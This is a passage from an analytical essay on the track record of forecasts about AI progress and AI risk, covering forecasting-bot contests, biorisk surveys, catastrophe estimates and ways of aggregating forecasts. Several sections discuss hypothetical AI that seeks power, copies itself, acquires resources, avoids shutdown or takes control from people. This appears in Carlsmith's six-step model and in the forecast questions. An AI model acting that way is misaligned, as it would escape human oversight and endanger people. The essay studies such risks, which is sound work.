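The gap between the teams in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from zero (*p* = 0.935). This does not prove that the teams were equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in spring. The Forecasting Research Institute had also found probable parity between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench.

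An ordinary model with a simple prompt is less impressive. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots would have ranked 33rd among 1,130 people in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in spring 2026. But most of those people answered few questions. The bot would also have ranked 33rd among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

The contests also show that a bigger pool can add little. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the team of ten. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. More than a third of the spring bots came from Metaculus and ran on the same prompt. The first few good bots remove most of the random error, and each weaker bot added after that brings errors it shares with many others.

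On mathematics, the best AI forecasters made the same mistake as the best people, with the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem. So a shortage of time or reading can't have been the main reason for that miss. A more likely cause is their reliance on historical base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, explains that an AI forecaster can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates, where a person would have to take shortcuts. He regards this as an enormous advantage over people. That is convincing for an election in Ethiopia, but there was no useful history of AI solving famous problems.

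FutureSearch's answer about colds has a similar gap. It called halving them "without transformative AI acceleration" an extraordinarily high bar. That may be right, but the question ran to 2040, and a full forecast should include the chance that AI does speed up medicine.

Unpredictability alone would make forecasts of AI too high about as often as too low, so it doesn't explain why skilled forecasters tended to expect slower progress. One could still argue that both people and machines have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think that human forecasters are already close to that limit on political events.

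AI forecasts are not independent of human ones, however, because AI systems learned from text that people wrote, much of it before the latest models existed, and they often see the crowd's forecast before giving their own. One failure on a 5% forecast is also weak evidence about an AI forecaster's skill, as it would be about a person's. That skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones.

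Metaculus's published averages combine AI questions with questions about sport, elections and petrol prices, so they can't show whether the habit of favouring the status quo explains the underestimates of AI progress. A direct test would give one model the same AI questions with and without the instruction to favour the status quo.

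## What do the track records say about forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters have a much shorter record on AI risk than on AI capabilities, and almost all of it concerns warning signs rather than harm. The AI Digest's survey for 2025, whose respondents forecast benchmark scores well, also included four risk questions. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and respondents estimated the probability that it would raise each rating. Epoch AI published the results.

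| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None; OpenAI dropped the category |

On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three linked questions are too few to establish much about skill, but the reasoning some respondents gave helps explain the miss on weapons. OpenAI's rules called for a "high" rating if a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create any such threat. Many respondents argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right. But the second condition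 was enough by itself, and they underestimated how much models would help non-experts.

OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so forecasters had to predict the company's decisions as well as the technology. When it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, the forecasts on that question became impossible to score.

### Biology: too low on a test, too high in the laboratory

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that one would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI gained various abilities. The median expert's figure rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test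 about troubleshooting experiments.

Experts surveyed thought that one AI ability would make a deadly epidemic five times as likely, and most of them did not expect AI to have it until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 already had it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they expected.

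The two risk figures imply that they saw little chance of an early pass. A forecast has to equal the average of its conditional versions, weighted by how likely each condition is. If *p* is the chance that AI passes the test in time, then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × (risk if AI does not pass)

The last term can't be negative, so *p* can be at most 20%. This limit is approximate, since the figures are medians and may come from different people.

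Forecasts of a laboratory experiment erred in the other direction. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner do laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

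Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe what 77 forecasters had expected.

| Median forecast of success | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the groups are small, so the ranking is uncertain. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters did worse than experts on every AI question. The trial was also small, with so few successes that the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

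Forecasters thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. This resembles the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work. Anyone who had raised their expectations of AI everywhere because of the test would have forecast the trial less accurately. Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change hurt their benchmark forecasts but probably helped them on the trial.

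After the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Nobody can check estimates of a global catastrophe in this way, and the estimates differ widely.

| Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median probability |
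|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 10% |

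The tournament and panel figures both come from the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel figures are from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the latest survey of its expert panel, LEAP. Good forecasters outside the tournament have given much higher figures. A reader of the tournament results pointed out that 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AI taking control from people by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. Tournament participants forecast different events, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

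The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports an even more alarming survey. Researchers there and at MIT questioned 272 experts in three anonymous rounds about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. A catastrophe means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

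LEAP's experts forecast much lower risk. They gave at most a one-in-four chance that a single AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. Part of the difference comes from the Queensland forecast's assumption that nobody acts. When the Queensland researchers asked about a world with practical safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The assumption also makes their forecast hard to score in 2031, because people will have taken some action by then.

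Wording affects estimates of tiny probabilities even more than it affected the surveys of AI researchers. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament announcement discuss an experiment with the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because they had thought more about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody in the discussion knew of a test. Karger, who ran the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the numbers could be too high or too low.

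### Whether short-term accuracy shows whom to believe

Superforecasters and experts argued for four months without changing each other's views, so the Forecasting Research Institute hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. After 38 questions had resolved, it compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

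This result rules out a strong link between forecasting skill and risk estimates but not a modest one, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. In the Good Judgment Project's polls, ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season had a correlation of only 0.38 with their rankings in the next. If the tournament's questions measured skill about as reliably, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would show up as about 0.12 (0.2 × √0.38). With 169 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08, so 0.12 couldn't be reliably distinguished from zero. Many of the questions also concerned climate technology and weapons, and forecasting the price of hydrogen may require different skills from forecasting the behaviour of an AI that nobody has built.

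The result weakens the popular argument that we should believe the lower estimates of AI risk because superforecasters made them. Superforecasters did give lower estimates, but among all participants, those who forecast better were not less worried. The argument for trusting the worried experts because they forecast AI benchmarks more accurately is no stronger, since it rests on four linked questions.

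Karger and colleagues noticed that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. That may be true, but it would apply equally to sceptics' forecasts for 2100. A person can also, without contradiction, expect ordinary progress for two years and great danger in thirty.

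The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from AI depends partly on when they expected advanced AI to arrive, and superforecasters now expect it sooner. Their extinction forecasts more than quadrupled if they assumed that artificial general intelligence or an economic transformation from AI would arrive by 2070. In 2022 they saw a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour fully by then. By spring 2026, LEAP's median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence, under a somewhat different definition, in 2047. Quadrupling the original 0.38% estimate gives about 1.5%, half the experts' 3%. Slow timelines could therefore explain a good part of the gap between superforecasters and experts, though the superforecasters surveyed in 2022 and 2026 were not the same people.

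### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The two groups discussed the subject for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it.

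At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%. A catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because the public and policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding.

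Participants also looked for questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

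The effect is so small because the sceptics thought this finding very unlikely. They gave it about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their risk estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. By the averaging rule, the opposite finding would lower their estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points. A question can only be expected to change someone's mind much if they are unsure of the answer.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic wrote that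 they considered even a 1% risk high.

Much of the dispute was about which history to treat as a base rate for AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of other large animals. No resolved question could have shown which base rate applies to AI.

### How the choice of average decides the answer

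When estimates are this far apart, the formula for combining them affects the result more than most of the individual forecasts do. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.2%, but the median and the average of log-odds, converted back to a probability, are both about 1%. A government that used the mean would see a risk about twelve times larger than if it used the median, and would treat AI as one of the greatest dangers it faces.

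As with the two bridge inspectors, the mean makes sense if at most one of the five forecasters is right, nobody knows which, and expected deaths are proportional to the probability. The mean also limits the damage from ignoring the right person, because it is always at least a fifth of the highest forecast. If the event happens, the mean's logarithmic score is therefore at most ln 5, or 1.6, worse than the best forecaster's. However, the 50% forecast contributes 10 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points, so the mean is mostly the opinion of one person, who may be careless or may want to shock people into acting.

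The median protects against that, but it would stay at 1% even if the two highest forecasters had good evidence and both moved to 99%. The log-odds average works well when forecasters have separate pieces of evidence, but it is sensitive to the lowest answer. If the least worried forecaster says one in a hundred million instead of one in ten thousand, the average falls from 1% to 0.16%, even though hardly anyone can tell such small probabilities apart.

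Under the logarithmic score, the mean beats the median here if events like this one happen more than about 4.6% of the time. This threshold doesn't help in choosing between them, because the forecasters disagree about how often such events happen.

The 2022 tournament shows how large the effect can be. The superforecasters' median for AI causing extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, commenting on the institute's summary, gave the highest first-stage answer as 21.9%. In a group of 80, that answer alone would add 0.27 percentage points to the mean, more than two thousand times the median. Another commenter noted that the lowest answer was zero, which would make a log-odds average zero. Anyone who publishes a single figure for such a question should also publish the spread of answers.

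### Multiplying steps

Another approach is to break a catastrophe into stages and multiply their probabilities. In the best-known example, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, divided the danger from AI that seeks power into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same steps, and Carlsmith compared the answers in *Superforecasting the premises*.

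| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses control for good | 40% | 5% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
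| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Whole question asked directly | not given | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. They were much less worried about the last three, where their probabilities multiply to 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. They saw a roughly 10% chance that AI would seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, but they expected people to regain control. The sixth step is partly a question of values, such as whether a future run by AI would be bad, and Carlsmith thought forecasting skill was less useful there.

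Critics say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the answer too low, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, and when judging each step they often forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. If six steps each have a true chance of 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%. The same caution can make survival look unlikely if a critic instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

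Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so any error would come from the estimates themselves. A forecaster can check for such errors by also estimating the overall probability directly, and Good Judgment's survey asked its superforecasters to compare the two results. Their direct estimate, 1%, was five times the product of the median estimates for each step, a gap in the direction the critics predict. But multiplying medians can create a gap by itself, because the person with the median answer on one step may have an extreme answer on another. The direct estimate could also be the less accurate one if it comes from a vague sense of dread or safety.

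Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing these results. He found the superforecasters' written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions. But he accepted that if higher numbers from them would have worried him more, lower ones should worry him less.

### What a trend line can contribute

Analysts can't extrapolate a catastrophe that has never happened, because every past value is zero and both a fitted line and a no-change forecast stay at zero. Laplace's rule, an old formula for events without precedent, puts the chance of a first occurrence in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* trials without one. But the result depends on which years the analyst counts as trials. Counting the 70 years since researchers founded the field of AI in 1956 gives 1.4% a year, and counting the four years since ChatGPT gives 17%.

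Trend lines can help with the abilities that a catastrophe would require, because evaluators measure those regularly. The estimate then has two parts:

risk = *p* × (risk with the ability) + (1 − *p*) × (risk without it)

A trend can improve the estimate of *p*, the chance of rapid progress, but the risks under rapid and slow progress still come from judgment. The panel put the risk at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If these were the only possibilities, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even a perfect forecast of progress can change the result only fivefold, while the two groups of 2023 ended up differing by a factor of more than 160.

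Historical data exist for some smaller harms. Americans reported $10.3 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. Continuing that rate gives about $87 billion in 2031. LEAP's median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so even the rapid-progress forecast implies that growth will slow. Three years is a short trend, and reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, but the 2031 figure will allow a fair comparison between expert judgment and simple extrapolation on an AI-related risk.

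### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed new tournaments that would still hold forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy. For long-term questions, organisers need a substitute for accuracy, such as the bonuses the 2022 tournament gave for predicting other participants' answers. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, and some readers took this as a reason to believe the lower figures.

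Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict the group well without any special insight. Most participants gave low estimates of the risk, and those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts also rewards errors that everyone shares. In 2022, the other participants' forecasts of AI progress were far too low, so a participant who expected the true pace would have scored no better for it.

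Another substitute is the conditional question, which pairs a distant outcome with an early sign. In a 2022–2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts to find such signs, and skilled generalists then estimated how much each one would change their view of the risk of extinction by 2100. The resulting questions were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invited the public to forecast the four best of these questions, each alongside the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people.

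The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of an informative question. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some early sign at 20%. If the sign appears, the sceptic will raise that 1% estimate to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 0.4%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is still 1%, but the sceptic has said in advance what evidence would change the estimate and by how much.

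Forecasts of early signs of AI risk also need precise terms. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models were already on the market.

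People may also fail to change their estimates as they said they would. In the biology study, the median expert expected a pass on the virology test to raise the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic fivefold from 0.3%. By the time Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial, o3 had already passed that test. Yet the forecasters' median for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the experts' starting estimate, even though the second survey also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two surveys had different respondents, and some forecasters may not have known about the result or may have doubted that the test measured real danger.
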